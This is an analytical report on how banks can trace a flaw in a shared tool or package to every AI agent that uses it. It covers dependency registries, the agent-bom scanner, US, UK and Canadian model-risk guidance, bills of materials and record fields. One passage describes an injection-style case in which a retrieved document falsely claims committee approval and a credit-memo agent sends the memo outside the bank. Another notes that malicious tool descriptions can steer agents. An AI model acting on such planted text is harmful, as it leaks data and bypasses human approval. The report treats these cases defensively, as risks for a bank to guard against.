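| 4. Add agents that delegate | Five further agents each delegate to one of the 30 | 35 |
| 5. Filter by version | Six of the 30 run only fixed versions, and one of the five delegates only to a fixed agent | 28 |
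| 6. Check the logs | 15 of the 24 remaining bound agents called the flawed function | 28, with 15 marked |
| 7. Rank by authority | Five of those 15 can write or pay | 28, with five at the top |

The final list contains 24 agents with a direct binding to an affected server and four that delegate to one of those agents. The bank should start with the five agents that called the flawed function and can change records or make payments.

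The other 23 still need attention. Nine of the bound agents have no recorded call but could still receive a malicious document, so any of the nine that can make payments should come soon after the first five. The four delegating agents need a different log check, which looks for documents they passed to an agent that parsed them. The seven agents that dropped out at step 5 don't need the fix, but some may have had a route to the flaw before their servers were updated, so their older logs are worth checking.

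Suppose the warning that reaches the bank mentions only the document server. Searching the registry for that server by name returns 18 of the 30 bound agents. At most six of the other 12 can be running only fixed versions, so the search misses at least six agents that are still affected. It also doesn't look for delegating agents. Starting from the library avoids these omissions because all three servers share it.

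Nearly half of this bank's agents are on the list. That share is plausible for a flaw in a widely used package. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found that a few common CVEs account for a large share of the affected packages. The study didn't cover agents, but the tool servers that agents use often rely on such packages.

### agent-bom

agent-bom is an open-source scanner that automates much of this search. agent-bom's *Blast Radius*, part of its developer's documentation, describes a trace in five steps. For each CVE, the tool finds the affected package, the MCP servers that depend on it, the agents that connect to those servers, the credentials accessible through those agents, and the tools an attacker could invoke.

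The agent-bom project page illustrates this with a flaw in `better-sqlite3`, a database package. The package is in a server called `sqlite-mcp`, which the coding application Cursor uses. From there, the trace reaches three credentials and four tools, one of which runs shell commands. The agent-bom output also gives the package version that fixes the flaw.

The agent-bom documentation uses "agent" in a slightly different sense, equating agents with clients. Many of the sources on the developer's list are coding assistants and editors. The developer says agent-bom can also find agents in agent frameworks, and it accepts an inventory file. A bank with its own payment agents would need to check that the tool identifies them as separate agents.

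The five-step trace doesn't cover one agent calling another, so on its own it would miss the bank's four delegating agents. A separate function, `context_graph`, uses breadth-first search to show how a compromise could spread from one server to others through shared agents. According to agent-bom's *MCP Tools Reference*, another function compares runtime logs with the CVE findings, which is similar to step 6.

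Its ranking is less suited to this task because it helps a security team choose which flaw to fix first, but not which agent to investigate first. Each CVE gets a score from 0 to 10, based partly on its technical severity, the estimated probability of exploitation and the number of affected agents.

agent-bom also ranks individual attack paths. Its developer says it compares them first by the quality of the evidence, then by known exploitation, severity, confidence in the evidence, a combined risk score and the number of credentials. When every path leads to the same flaw, known exploitation and severity will usually be the same, so they won't help to rank the paths. The number of credentials is a poor measure of an agent's authority, since one credential that allows payments is more dangerous than five that allow only reading. The bank would still need its own record of what each agent may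 do.

When someone asks whether a new CVE affects them, agent-bom reports either "affected" or "not found in what was scanned", never "safe". It can save time by matching the CVE against stored scans, but a stored scan may predate the latest server update. According to another version of the agent-bom documentation, the label "Path verified" requires complete, fresh evidence for every link in the path. Even then, agent-bom's package page warns that a path in the graph does not prove execution or exploitation.

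Agent-bom appears to have no published independent tests. Its developer's demonstrations run real scanning code on modelled infrastructure, and the developer states that they are not evidence from customers. The project also seems small, with one maintainer and 611 weekly downloads listed on Socket's *agent-bom* page.

The closest independent evidence concerns other scanners. *Rethinking MCP Security* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight security scanners on 37,288 working MCP servers. It considered only scanners with more than 200 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The eight did not include agent-bom, which had 16 stars in April 2026, according to the open-source project index ecosyste.ms.

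At least one scanner flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, and on average only 45.53% were correct. They also tested the scanners on 38 servers with known CVEs. On average, each scanner detected 24.17% of the cases it analysed. The best detected 26 of 35, and three detected none.

These figures don't show how accurate agent-bom is, because most of the scanners look for suspicious behaviour or wording, whereas agent-bom's trace begins by matching package versions against published advisories, which is an easier problem. The study does show that an alarming total reveals little about a scanner's accuracy. Before relying on agent-bom, an organisation could install a package with a known flaw on an isolated test server, connect a few test agents to it, and check whether agent-bom lists every agent.

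## Per-model review compared with a shared registry

A search through bindings can start only when someone knows which component has the flaw. Banks also review each of their models on a schedule, and a reviewer might find a flaw in a tool even if no one has announced it. Sarmah argues for a registry by comparing it with these reviews, so the argument depends on how they work and what they would miss.

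### How banks review their models

For fifteen years, US banks used the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) as their standard. It was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it.

The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower will default. Before a bank uses a model, people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval should validate it. They assess whether the design and data make sense, set up monitoring to check that the model keeps working as intended, and compare its estimates with what happened. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should tightly restrict its use,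 until the deficiencies are resolved.

After that, the bank should review each model at least once a year to decide whether it is working and whether the existing validation is still sufficient. The agencies said this review could simply affirm earlier work. They considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, but did not specify how long it should be. A material change to the model should also lead to validation.

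The bank should also keep a firm-wide inventory of its models, with one party responsible for it. The inventory shows each model's purpose and validation dates, among other things.

### The rules since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

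In a paper dated four days earlier, Szpruch and colleagues wrote that the requirements in SR 11-7 and similar foreign guidance "remain binding" as AI systems become more agentic. For US banks, that was out of date within a week. The statement on the Visual Summary page that financial agents operate under SR 11-7 is also out of date. Neither mistake undermines the idea of a registry, which a bank can adopt voluntarily, but a US bank can no longer cite SR 11-7 as the reason for reviewing its agents.

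The new guidance is also looser for the models it does cover. The agencies no longer expect an annual review, and the timing now depends on factors such as a model's purpose and how often it changes. They describe an inventory as common industry practice instead of telling banks to maintain one. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

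A US bank could therefore follow SR 26-2 closely and have a model inventory with no agents in it. Suppose a lending agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model and a PDF reader. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. It also leaves out the PDF reader, because the new definition of a model excludes ordinary software. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to base its controls for anything outside the guidance on its general risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the agencies also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators to discuss agent risk with banks in shared terms.

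British and Canadian regulators made no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since May 2024 to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It covers every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether or not a vendor built it. In April 2026, the regulator's *LIAF01/26* (2026) widened the use of *SS1/23* by requiring the same firms to assess how they manage stress-test models against it. A table by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists no AI-specific rules from the regulator beyond this framework.

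*Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model names AI methods and requires only that a model process input data to generate results, so an invoice agent could count as one. Each model's risk rating will determine how often the institution reviews it.

OSFI wants the inventory to be accurate and always up to date, but institutions may leave out models with negligible risk. That exemption is sensible for deciding what to validate but less so for tracing a flaw, because an agent that only summarises documents might be rated negligible and still give an attacker a way into a shared tool server.

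### The hidden-flaw argument

Spelled out, Sarmah's argument that per-model review can leave a flaw in a tool hidden has four premises:

1. Agents share components.
2. Reviewers examine one agent at a time.
3. A review may not examine the agent's tools.
4. Someone who finds a flaw cannot tell which other agents it affects without a shared record.

If all four are true, a flaw could remain in many agents long after a reviewer found it in one of them.

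Agents at large financial institutions share components. Hsu and colleagues report that JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run internal platforms for building agents, comparable to those at BNY and Stripe. Hsu and colleagues do not report how many agents typically depend on the same tool, so the scale of the problem is uncertain.

Validators do examine one model at a time, but SR 11-7 covers more than validation. In it, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to consider the risk from their models both individually and in the aggregate. Their list of what adds to aggregate risk starts with models that depend on one another or share the same assumptions, data or methods, and ends with "any other factors that could adversely affect several models". The named examples are statistical, and a banker in 2011 would probably not have thought of a shared tool such as a PDF reader, but a flawed tool that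 many agents use fits the last item. The agencies kept the list almost word for word in SR 26-2.

The old approach acknowledged shared dependencies but had a practical weakness. Each model had a validator and a review date, but the agencies described no equivalent routine for a component that several models share.

The premise about tools is weaker than it looks, because the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to validate all of a model's components, including the part that brings in data and anything bought from a vendor. They also wanted controls to ensure the code was correct and only approved people could change it. Anyone applying those standards to the invoice agent would examine its PDF reader.

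They would probably examine it for the wrong kind of defect, though. A model validator checks whether the reader extracts the right amounts from invoices. A reader can do that perfectly and still run malicious code hidden in a PDF. When a vendor withholds its code, the agencies suggested relying more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how outputs respond to small changes in inputs. Neither would reveal a security flaw except by luck. The Profiles proposed by Hsu and colleagues are also not meant to establish whether an agent's cybersecurity is adequate.

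The need for a shared record is the strongest of the four premises. Under SR 11-7, risk-control staff were supposed to tell the relevant people throughout the bank about problems and the plan for fixing them, so they had to know who those people were.

A bank's model inventory can do the job of a shared registry if every affected agent's entry names PDF reader A in the same way and staff can search the entries by component. The entries are then bindings, even if the bank doesn't call them that. The Federal Reserve and OCC said it was "useful" for a model inventory to list each model's underlying components, which could include other models. A bank can also keep a registry and continue to review each agent. The useful comparison is therefore between reviews whose findings staff can match to other agents and reviews whose findings are recorded only in one agent's file.

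Ordinary vulnerability scanning further weakens the hidden-flaw argument. Once a CVE is public, a scanner can report the affected package on a tool server within hours, without waiting for an annual review. The argument therefore applies mainly to flaws with no public advisory, such as a malicious tool description or a mistake in the bank's own code. It also applies to flaws that scanners miss, which may be common. In tests by An and colleagues, the average scanner detected only about a quarter of the known vulnerabilities in the cases it analysed. A scanner that reports a flawed server also may not identify the agents that use it.

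### Twenty-four reviews of one flaw

A rough calculation shows what per-model review can and cannot do. Suppose 24 of a bank's agents use a tool with an unannounced flaw, and the bank reviews each agent once a year. Assume that each review independently has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, a figure guessed for illustration.

Each review misses the flaw with probability 0.8, so the chance that all 24 miss it is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one finds it during the year is about 99.5%. If the bank spaces the reviews evenly, the chance that one of the first three finds the flaw is almost even, and the third takes place less than seven weeks into the year.

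On average, however, only 24 × 0.2 = 4.8 of the reviews find the flaw. The other 19 or so agents pass with it still in place. If each owner could learn of the flaw only from their own agent's review, it would take 16 years to reach a 50% chance that all 24 owners knew. No bank would leave its agents unchanged for that long, but waiting for the next round of reviews is a poor way to find the other affected agents.

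On these assumptions, Sarmah is mostly wrong about discovery. The bank will almost certainly learn of the flaw long before it has reviewed every agent, but passing the finding on will be harder.

The five successful reviews may appear to describe different flaws. One validator might report that the invoice agent fails on certain attachments, while another reports that the expenses agent sometimes stops responding. If both treat the problem as a defect in their own agent, nobody will search for other affected agents. A registry helps only after someone has traced the symptom to PDF reader A and named the reader in the finding.

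The calculation also overstates the chance that per-model review finds the flaw, because it treats reviews as independent. Reviews in the same bank probably aren't, since validators may share training, test files and a checklist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the checklist omits tools, in which case every review misses the flaw, and that each review has a 40% chance of finding it if the checklist includes them. Each review still has a 20% chance overall, and the average number of successful reviews is still 4.8, but the chance that anyone finds the flaw falls from 99.5% to 50%.

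### Validating a capability once

Szpruch and colleagues worry more about repeated work than about hidden flaws. They illustrate the overlap between workflows with three uses of agents:

- Customer checks, in which an agent reads the documents a bank collects to verify its customers and writes a structured summary for internal review.
- Validation reports, in which an agent compares a report on one of the bank's models with internal and supervisory standards.
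- Credit memos, in which an agent drafts or critiques a document that may influence a lending decision.

Between them, these need only four capabilities:

| Capability | Customer checks | Validation reports | Credit memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract and structure text from long documents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retrieve information from approved sources and cite it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate figures with deterministic code | No | No | Yes |
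| Draft and release documents under policy rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Validating every capability separately for each use would take nine validations. Under the proposal, the bank validates each of the four capabilities once and keeps the results in an evidence pack. The team building a capability identifies how it could fail, writes tests for those failures and proposes acceptable error rates. An independent team then challenges the methods and thresholds. When another workflow uses the capability, it inherits the tests, thresholds and monitoring by default, and reviewers concentrate on how the new use differs.

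In one scenario, for example, bank policy requires company accounts to be no more than 18 months old, but the agent retrieves accounts that are 26 months old. A language model might overlook this, especially if more recent dates appear elsewhere in its context. A date check built into the retrieval capability would catch the old accounts every time, and other workflows could use the same check with their own limits.

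(A bank copying the scheme should not copy the paper's numbering. C1 means retrieval in the detailed credit memo example but text extraction in the later list. In a registry, that sort of inconsistency would send a search to the wrong agents.)

The argument for reuse is sensible, but Szpruch and colleagues do not measure how much work it saves. They warn that without reliable catalogues, logs and change control, talk of reuse "risks masking a relocation of effort rather than a reduction in it".

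Reuse can also reduce the number of chances to notice a flaw. If one shared validation replaces 24 separate reviews of a tool, a mistake in that validation affects every agent. The table extends the earlier calculation, again assuming that reviews are independent and that each has a 20% chance of detecting the flaw. It also assumes that the registry lists all 24 agents and that someone uses it whenever a review detects the flaw.

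| Arrangement | Chance that anyone notices the flaw in a year | Exposed agents identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 24 separate reviews, findings not shared | 99.5% | 4.8 |
| One shared review, findings passed on through the registry | 20% | 4.8 |
| 24 separate reviews, findings passed on through the registry | 99.5% | 23.9 |

The middle row is too pessimistic, since validators who examine a tool only once can do so much more thoroughly. If they had an 80% chance of noticing the flaw, the shared review would identify 19.2 agents on average. A bank that reuses evidence should therefore use some of the time it saves to examine the shared tools more deeply, including with a security test. It should also encourage reviewers of individual agents to question the inherited evidence when something looks wrong.

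### The claimed saving of 60–70%

Sarmah estimates that reuse would cut the cost of validation by roughly 60–70% in an example where ten agents share four capabilities. The bank carries out four full validations and ten smaller "incremental" reviews, one for each agent.

Sarmah compares this with an inconsistent baseline. In the prose, Sarmah counts 40 full validations, one for each capability in each agent, but the cost model on the same page uses ten, one for each agent.

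Let *r* be the cost of an incremental review as a fraction of the cost of a full validation. Reuse then costs 4 + 10*r*, and the saving is:

- 1 − (4 + 10*r*)/10 = 0.6 − *r*, compared with ten validations
- 1 − (4 + 10*r*)/40 = 0.9 − 0.25*r*, compared with 40 validations

| Cost of an incremental review (*r*) | Saving compared with 10 validations | Saving compared with 40 validations |
|---|---|---|
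| 0 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 77.5% |
| 1 | −40% | 65% |

With a baseline of ten validations, the saving is at most 60%, and only if incremental reviews are free. With a baseline of 40, a saving of 60–70% means that an incremental review costs 0.8 to 1.2 times as much as a full validation, which contradicts Sarmah's assumption that incremental reviews are much cheaper.

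The two baselines are consistent if we charitably assume that validating a whole agent costs four times as much as validating one capability, so that ten agent validations cost the same as 40 capability validations. The claimed saving would then follow if an incremental review costs 20–30% as much as validating a whole agent. That seems plausible, but Sarmah doesn't state it or provide any costs from a real bank.

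The example also assumes that all ten agents use all four capabilities. In the three workflows that Szpruch and colleagues describe, reuse would replace nine capability validations with four, plus three incremental reviews. If an incremental review takes about as much work as validating one capability, as the charitable reading roughly implies, reuse saves only 22% of the work. The saving would grow as the bank added more workflows. None of these figures includes the work of building and maintaining the catalogue.

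Even a well-supported saving would concern the cost of approving agents. It would not establish that a registry finds exposed agents any faster.

### What only a review in context can find

A bank must still review individual agents, however good its registry and evidence packs are. Hsu and colleagues accept that capability catalogues can reduce the cost of assurance, but they would still require a separate Profile for each deployed combination of capabilities. The setting and the way the capabilities work together can change what an agent can do and how it might fail.

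The credit memo agent can fail even if none of its tools has a vulnerability. Suppose it retrieves a third-party document stating that the credit committee has approved the memo for release. The agent treats this as approval and sends the memo outside the bank. The retrieval tool returned the document accurately, and the release tool carried out the agent's request. A registry search would have no starting point because no component is flawed in the usual sense. To find the problem, someone has to test the whole workflow and ask what counts as approval. Szpruch and colleagues propose that the surrounding software block the release unless it has an authenticated record of a person's approval.

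How much a mistake matters also depends on context. A retrieval error might leave a customer summary incomplete, but the same error in a credit memo could affect a loan. In another scenario from the paper, the agent counts some of a company's earnings twice and reports a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82, which overstates how comfortably the company can meet its debt costs. A test of the calculation capability could catch this error, but judging how it would have affected the lending decision requires someone who knows the loan.

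Szpruch and colleagues use the term "orchestration drift" for a gradual change in the paths an agent tends to take, even when no single run breaks a rule. An agent might come to rely on one source of information or decline to answer less often. Its bindings would stay the same, so the registry would not show the change. But the change could matter a great deal if the source it now relies on were compromised.

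Reviews in context and registry searches therefore complement each other. A reviewer who knows the workflow can discover a dangerous combination of tools that are each sound on their own, such as the news and preferences tools that together leak an access token. The registry can then help the bank find other agents with the same combination.

### Does sharing tools concentrate the harm?

One partly valid objection to a registry of approved tools is that it may encourage teams to use the same few, so a single flaw could affect all their agents at once.

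Suppose any tool has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, and that flaws in different tools are independent. A bank with 24 agents could give each its own tool, have them all share one, or do something in between:

| Arrangement | Exposed agents per year, on average | Chance that at least one agent is exposed | Chance that all 24 are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate tools | 1.2 | 71% | Almost zero |
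| Two tools, each with 12 agents | 1.2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| One shared tool | 1.2 | 5% | 5% |

The average is the same in every case, but incidents are spread very differently over the years. With separate tools, the bank would have a small incident in most years, with only a 3% chance that a flaw would affect more than three agents in the same year. With one shared tool, it would typically have many years without an incident and then lose all 24 agents at once.

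If every exposed agent did the same amount of damage, the average annual damage would be the same whether the agents shared one tool or used 24 separate ones. In practice, 24 simultaneous failures are probably more than 24 times as bad as one. Staff might be able to process invoices by hand while three agents are out of service, but not while all of them are. But the bank has to investigate and fix a flaw in a shared tool only once, whereas with separate tools it has to keep track of 24 sets of updates.

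Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat the same problem mathematically. They are Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity. In their model, many agents share one foundation model, the general-purpose AI model on which developers build them. A measure of the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that stays in place however many agents there are. Adding agents doesn't spread the risk, because they all depend on the same thing. The paper is mainly about foundation models, but the reasoning carries over to tools, and it treats a poisoned dependency as the same kind of common shock. (The numerical parameters are illustrative, so the paper doesn't establish how large the floor is for a real bank.)

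Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and detection after the fact cannot remove this floor. The bank has to prevent the harm or reduce the shared dependence. That is a fair criticism of relying on a registry alone. A quick search might let the bank disconnect 24 agents within an hour, but it won't reverse a payment that one of them made before anyone knew about the flaw.

The 5% rate may also be too low or too high for a shared tool. An attacker gains much more by compromising a tool used by 24 agents than one used by a single agent, perhaps for the same effort. Nagaraj and Lee find that under those conditions, the floor rises with the number of agents. But a bank can examine one tool much more closely than it could examine 24. If that reduced the yearly chance of a serious flaw from 5% to 2%, the average number of exposed agents would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5, though any flaw that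 did occur would still reach all 24.

Doing without a shared registry may not prevent concentration. Teams that choose their own PDF readers may choose products that contain the same parsing package, as with the three servers in the invented bank. Their agents would then be about as concentrated as if they shared one reader, but nobody would know. A registry that records packages as well as tools would reveal the overlap.

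A bank that validates by capability can still use more than one tool. It could approve two PDF readers for text extraction, check that they don't share parsing code, and assign half the agents to each. That would reduce the chance of exposing all 24 agents from 5% to 0.25%, but almost double the chance of exposing at least 12. A second reader also needs its own tests and updates, so using two makes most sense for work that must not stop entirely.

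## What each inventory record must contain

A registry can show that two PDF readers share a parsing package only if someone has recorded the package. Responders will want many other facts once a flaw is discovered, and they won't have time to collect them then. The questions they will ask are a good guide to what each record should contain.

| Question after a flaw | Field | What goes wrong without it |
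|---|---|---|
| Which component and version has the flaw? | Identifier, version and file hash | Flawed and fixed copies look the same |
| What is inside it? | Link to a list of its packages | The search can't get from a package to a tool server |
| Which agents use it? | Bindings, with start and end dates | Staff have to ask every team |
| Where do they run? | Every running copy and its location | A team fixes one copy and leaves another |
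| Under whose credentials? | The accounts that the agent and the tool server use | Nobody knows which passwords and keys to replace |
| With what authority? | Permitted actions, data and approvals | An agent that makes payments waits behind one that writes summaries |
| Who owns them? | A business owner and a technical owner | Nobody can authorise a shutdown, or nobody can carry it out |
| How can someone switch them off? | A tested procedure and its side effects | Staff shut down more than they need to |

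*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, includes both kinds of owner and a kill switch in its minimum controls. Two owners make sense because the accounts manager, not an engineer, should decide whether suppliers can be paid late, but probably needs the engineer to disconnect the invoice agent.

The paper also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. If the invoice agent logs in with an employee's account, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee opened a file, and changing the password will lock the employee out too. The agent should have its own account, and the record should name that account.

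### A sample record

This is what a responder might see for the invoice agent's use of PDF reader A. All the details are invented.

```
BINDING      B-0042: agent A-0007 uses tool T-0013
             In use since 4 May 2026; last confirmed 6 October 2026
AGENT        A-0007, invoice agent, release 5.1
             Accepts files from A-0011, help-desk agent
CAPABILITY   Text extraction, contract version 1.2
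TOOL         T-0013, PDF reader A, version 2.3
             Description hash: sha256:7c1e...
SERVER       S-0004, document server, build 118
             File hash: sha256:a94f...
PACKAGES     Bill of materials for build 118 (complete)
LOCATION     Production, on hosts docs-1 and docs-2
CREDENTIALS  Agent: account svc-invoice
             Server: account svc-documents (reads all shared folders)
AUTHORITY    Read invoice inbox and purchase orders; propose payments
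             A person must approve every payment
OWNERS       Business: accounts payable manager
             Technical: finance systems team
OFF SWITCH   Remove T-0013 from the agent's tool list
             Tested 2 September 2026; staff then enter invoices by hand
LOGS         Agent and server logs, kept for 13 months
```

The "contract version" is the version of what the capability promises to do, as distinct from the software that does it.

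The company can store the details of each server, agent, tool and capability once, in that item's own entry, instead of typing them for every binding. Software can then assemble the full record from the identifiers. If the document server's details were copied into 18 records, an upgrade would require 18 edits, and someone would eventually miss one.

When an agent stops using a tool, the company should keep the record of that binding and add an end date. If attackers were exploiting a tool in June, the company needs to investigate every agent that used it in June, including any that have since switched to another tool.

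The server's account is easy to leave out of the record because it belongs to no particular agent. In this example it is the most worrying entry, because it can read every shared folder, not just one inbox.

### Identifiers, versions and hashes

Each record needs a stable identifier, such as T-0013, because tool names can change. If the finance systems team renames PDF reader A "document intake", a search for the old name may find nothing. The identifier stays with the tool permanently, and nobody reuses it after the tool is removed.

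Packages already have a public scheme of this kind, the package URL. For example, `pkg:pypi/example-parser@3.2.0` means version 3.2.0 of the package example-parser from PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a registry where developers share agents, recommends similar identifiers because links between registries are fragile without them.

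Pinning a component means configuring whatever uses it to accept only one exact version. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* lists not pinning versions as a common mistake, because agents then pick up new versions that nobody has reviewed. Each unplanned update also makes the registry wrong. But a pin keeps a flawed version in place until someone changes it, so a company that pins its tools has to watch for fixes.

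Each record needs a file hash as well as a version number, because a publisher can release different files under the same number, and a team can rebuild the document server with another parsing package without changing the server's version. A file hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the hash of the running server matches the one in the record, the files are the same. Comparing hashes doesn't show whether the files are safe or, if the hashes differ, what changed.

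Tool descriptions need their own hashes, since a malicious description can steer an agent while the code stays the same. *AgentRiskBOM* includes a field for this. Software should put the description into a standard form before computing the hash, or harmless reordering of its fields will look like tampering.

Pautsch and colleagues apply the same method to whole registry entries. AgentHub stores each version of an entry permanently under its hash, and anyone who retrieves the entry can recompute the hash to check it. Facts that change, such as whether an agent version is still active, go into a separate log. This would suit an internal registry too, because it preserves the old entries that an investigation needs.

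### What a software bill of materials lists

The packages line in the sample record points to a software bill of materials. The current baseline for these lists is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from 13 other countries helped to write. For each component, the list should give its name, version, producer, identifiers and dependency relationships. The July 2026 update added the component's licence, its hash and the method used to compute the hash.

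The list should also record who made it, when, and with what software. These details matter because a list made from source code can differ from one made from the finished program. CISA also expects authors to state explicitly what they don't know. They should mark such entries "unknown" so that someone investigates, because a blank entry could just mean there was nothing to list.

CISA calls the list a "nested inventory". The document server might contain a PDF library, which contains a font library, which contains a package for decompressing data. CISA accepts either one document that covers every level or linked documents, one for each component. Linked documents are easier to maintain when several servers contain the same library.

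A bill of materials for the document server answers the first two questions in the table, but not the other six. It doesn't identify the invoice agent or show that the agent can propose payments. CISA acknowledges that AI systems and cloud services may need additional elements but leaves them out of the document's scope. (With its G7 partners, CISA published separate guidance on bills of materials for AI in May 2026.)

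### CycloneDX

CycloneDX is a widely used format for bills of materials. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes it, and the standards body Ecma International has adopted it. OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 Released* announces the current version and highlights improvements in cryptography, intellectual property and control over who may receive a document, but it doesn't announce any fields for an agent's authority.

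According to OWASP, CycloneDX has let authors list services since version 1.2, along with their providers, the kinds of data they handle and their relationships to components. A company can therefore record a remote tool server as a service even if it can't list the packages inside. Since version 1.3, authors have also been able to state how complete the list is. Ecma International describes other types of bills of materials for cloud services and machine-learning models.

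CycloneDX 2.0 will add features for describing agents. OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* gives autumn 2026 as the release date, with Ecma's approval expected in December. A document in the new format will be able to declare what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where it needs human approval, and to record what the agent has been observed to do.

The contract agent might be allowed to use either PDF reader but have only ever called reader B. If its record separates declared from observed behaviour, the company would put the agent on the watch list after a flaw is found in reader A, instead of treating it as a current user.

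Version 2.0 should also make VEX statements easier to check. OWASP plans an eight-point scale that runs from the component being present to attackers having exploited the flaw in the wild. The same document could include a supplier's conclusion that a product is not affected and an independent party's conclusion that it is, each with its evidence. These features are still planned, and it is not yet clear how many scanners and registries will support them.

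### What AgentHub and AgentRiskBOM add

An AgentHub entry contains much of what a bill of materials leaves out. It lists the agent's capabilities, the protocols and addresses through which others can reach it, its permissions, and its dependencies. Its log records when and why a version is deprecated, retired or revoked. The registry should never return a revoked or retired version to software that requests an agent.

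Tracing dependencies backwards from a flawed package would identify the published agents that contain it, but not where a company runs them. AgentHub is meant for sharing agents, so its entries describe what a publisher released. A company would therefore need its own record of deployments, credentials and owners.

The only results so far concern finding a suitable agent for a task. Pautsch and colleagues ran eight agents, in four pairs with overlapping abilities, and wrote 24 requests that each had one best match. Combined keyword and meaning-based search ranked the best match first for 83% of the requests, in about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, accuracy fell to 74% and the process took 101 seconds. They didn't test searching for the agents that use a given component.

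*AgentRiskBOM* focuses on a deployed agent's authority. Some of its fields help with ranking, such as credential scope and approval rules. Others cover the agent's owner and environment, each tool's source and side effects, the available logs, and an emergency stop. It links to existing bills of materials for packages and models.

The evaluation covered 13 open-source agents, including coding assistants, document-retrieval agents and multi-agent systems. It used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as credential misuse and missing approvals. For each category, it tested whether a record contained the fields a reviewer would need to notice that risk.

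| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Records that fit the format | 13 of 13 |
| Kinds of information covered, out of 16 | AgentRiskBOM 14; machine-learning bill 2; AI bill 1.5; software bill 1 |
| Applicable risk categories that a reviewer could notice | AgentRiskBOM 100%; AI bill 20.9%; software bill 10.5% |
| Deliberate changes detected | 33 of 33 |

The comparison with other bills of materials is weaker evidence for AgentRiskBOM than the scores suggest, because its designers chose the 16 kinds of information compared. AgentRiskBOM scores full marks on 13 of them, and every other format scores zero on those 13. One of the 13, a "forensic readiness score", is a feature of AgentRiskBOM itself. On the software dependency inventory, where a package search has to start, AgentRiskBOM scores only half a mark, while an ordinary bill of materials scores a full one. The two records should therefore be used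 together, as the designers intend.

In the test of deliberate changes, the designers edited the records, for example by adding a tool, raising an agent's autonomy or removing an approval step. The software compared the old and new records and found all 33 changes. This shows that the comparison works, but not that anyone would notice a change to a live agent whose record stayed the same.

The risk scores are useful mainly for ranking agents. When the designers rescored the agents with a different formula, the rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. A rule that required urgent action for every "high" agent would therefore depend heavily on the formula.

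For tracing a flaw, the most useful finding may be that these agents would leave little evidence. Their records were also scored out of 100 on whether someone could reconstruct an incident, based on factors such as logging, log retention and tool description hashes. The average was 34.6 for the coding agents and 21.0 for those that retrieve documents. A company deploying such an agent would probably have to add its own logging before it could tell which functions the agent had called.

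### When a record stops at "document retrieval"

Szpruch and colleagues chose capabilities as the unit to govern because tools get replaced. In the four-agent company, a search by capability returned one agent that didn't use the flawed reader and missed one that did. A record that lists only capabilities also doesn't show when an agent later changes tools. If a bank approved 12 agents for "document retrieval", seven using search tool X and five using search tool Y, and then moved four of the seven to a new tool, Z, the record would still list all 12 under "document retrieval".

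If tool X has a flaw, searching the bank's inventory for "document retrieval" returns all 12 agents, though only three are exposed. The bank needs a record for validation that stays the same when it replaces a tool, and a record for tracing flaws that changes with the tool.

In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (August 2026) propose an architecture in which one record holds separate version numbers for a capability's contract and its provider. The contract describes the capability's inputs, outputs and side effects, and the provider is the particular software or person that does the work. In their sample entry, a capability for summarising cases has contract version 1.0, while the workflow that currently provides it has implementation version 2026.07.3.

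A provider can upgrade its software without changing the contract version, provided that the inputs, outputs, side effects and meaning stay compatible. A change that breaks compatibility requires a new contract version. The table applies this to text extraction, assuming a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.4 of reader A:

| Event | Contract version | Implementation | Affected by the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
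| The company approves reader A | 1.2 | Reader A 2.3 | Yes |
| It installs the fix | 1.2 | Reader A 2.5 | No |
| It switches to reader B | 1.2 | Reader B 4.1 | No |
| It adopts a new output format | 2.0 | Reader B 5.0 | No |

Three of the rows list contract version 1.2, but the flaw affects only one of them. A validator can search by contract and a responder by implementation, using the same record. The contract version can't show whether an upgrade is safe, because an update may introduce a serious security flaw while keeping every input and output compatible.

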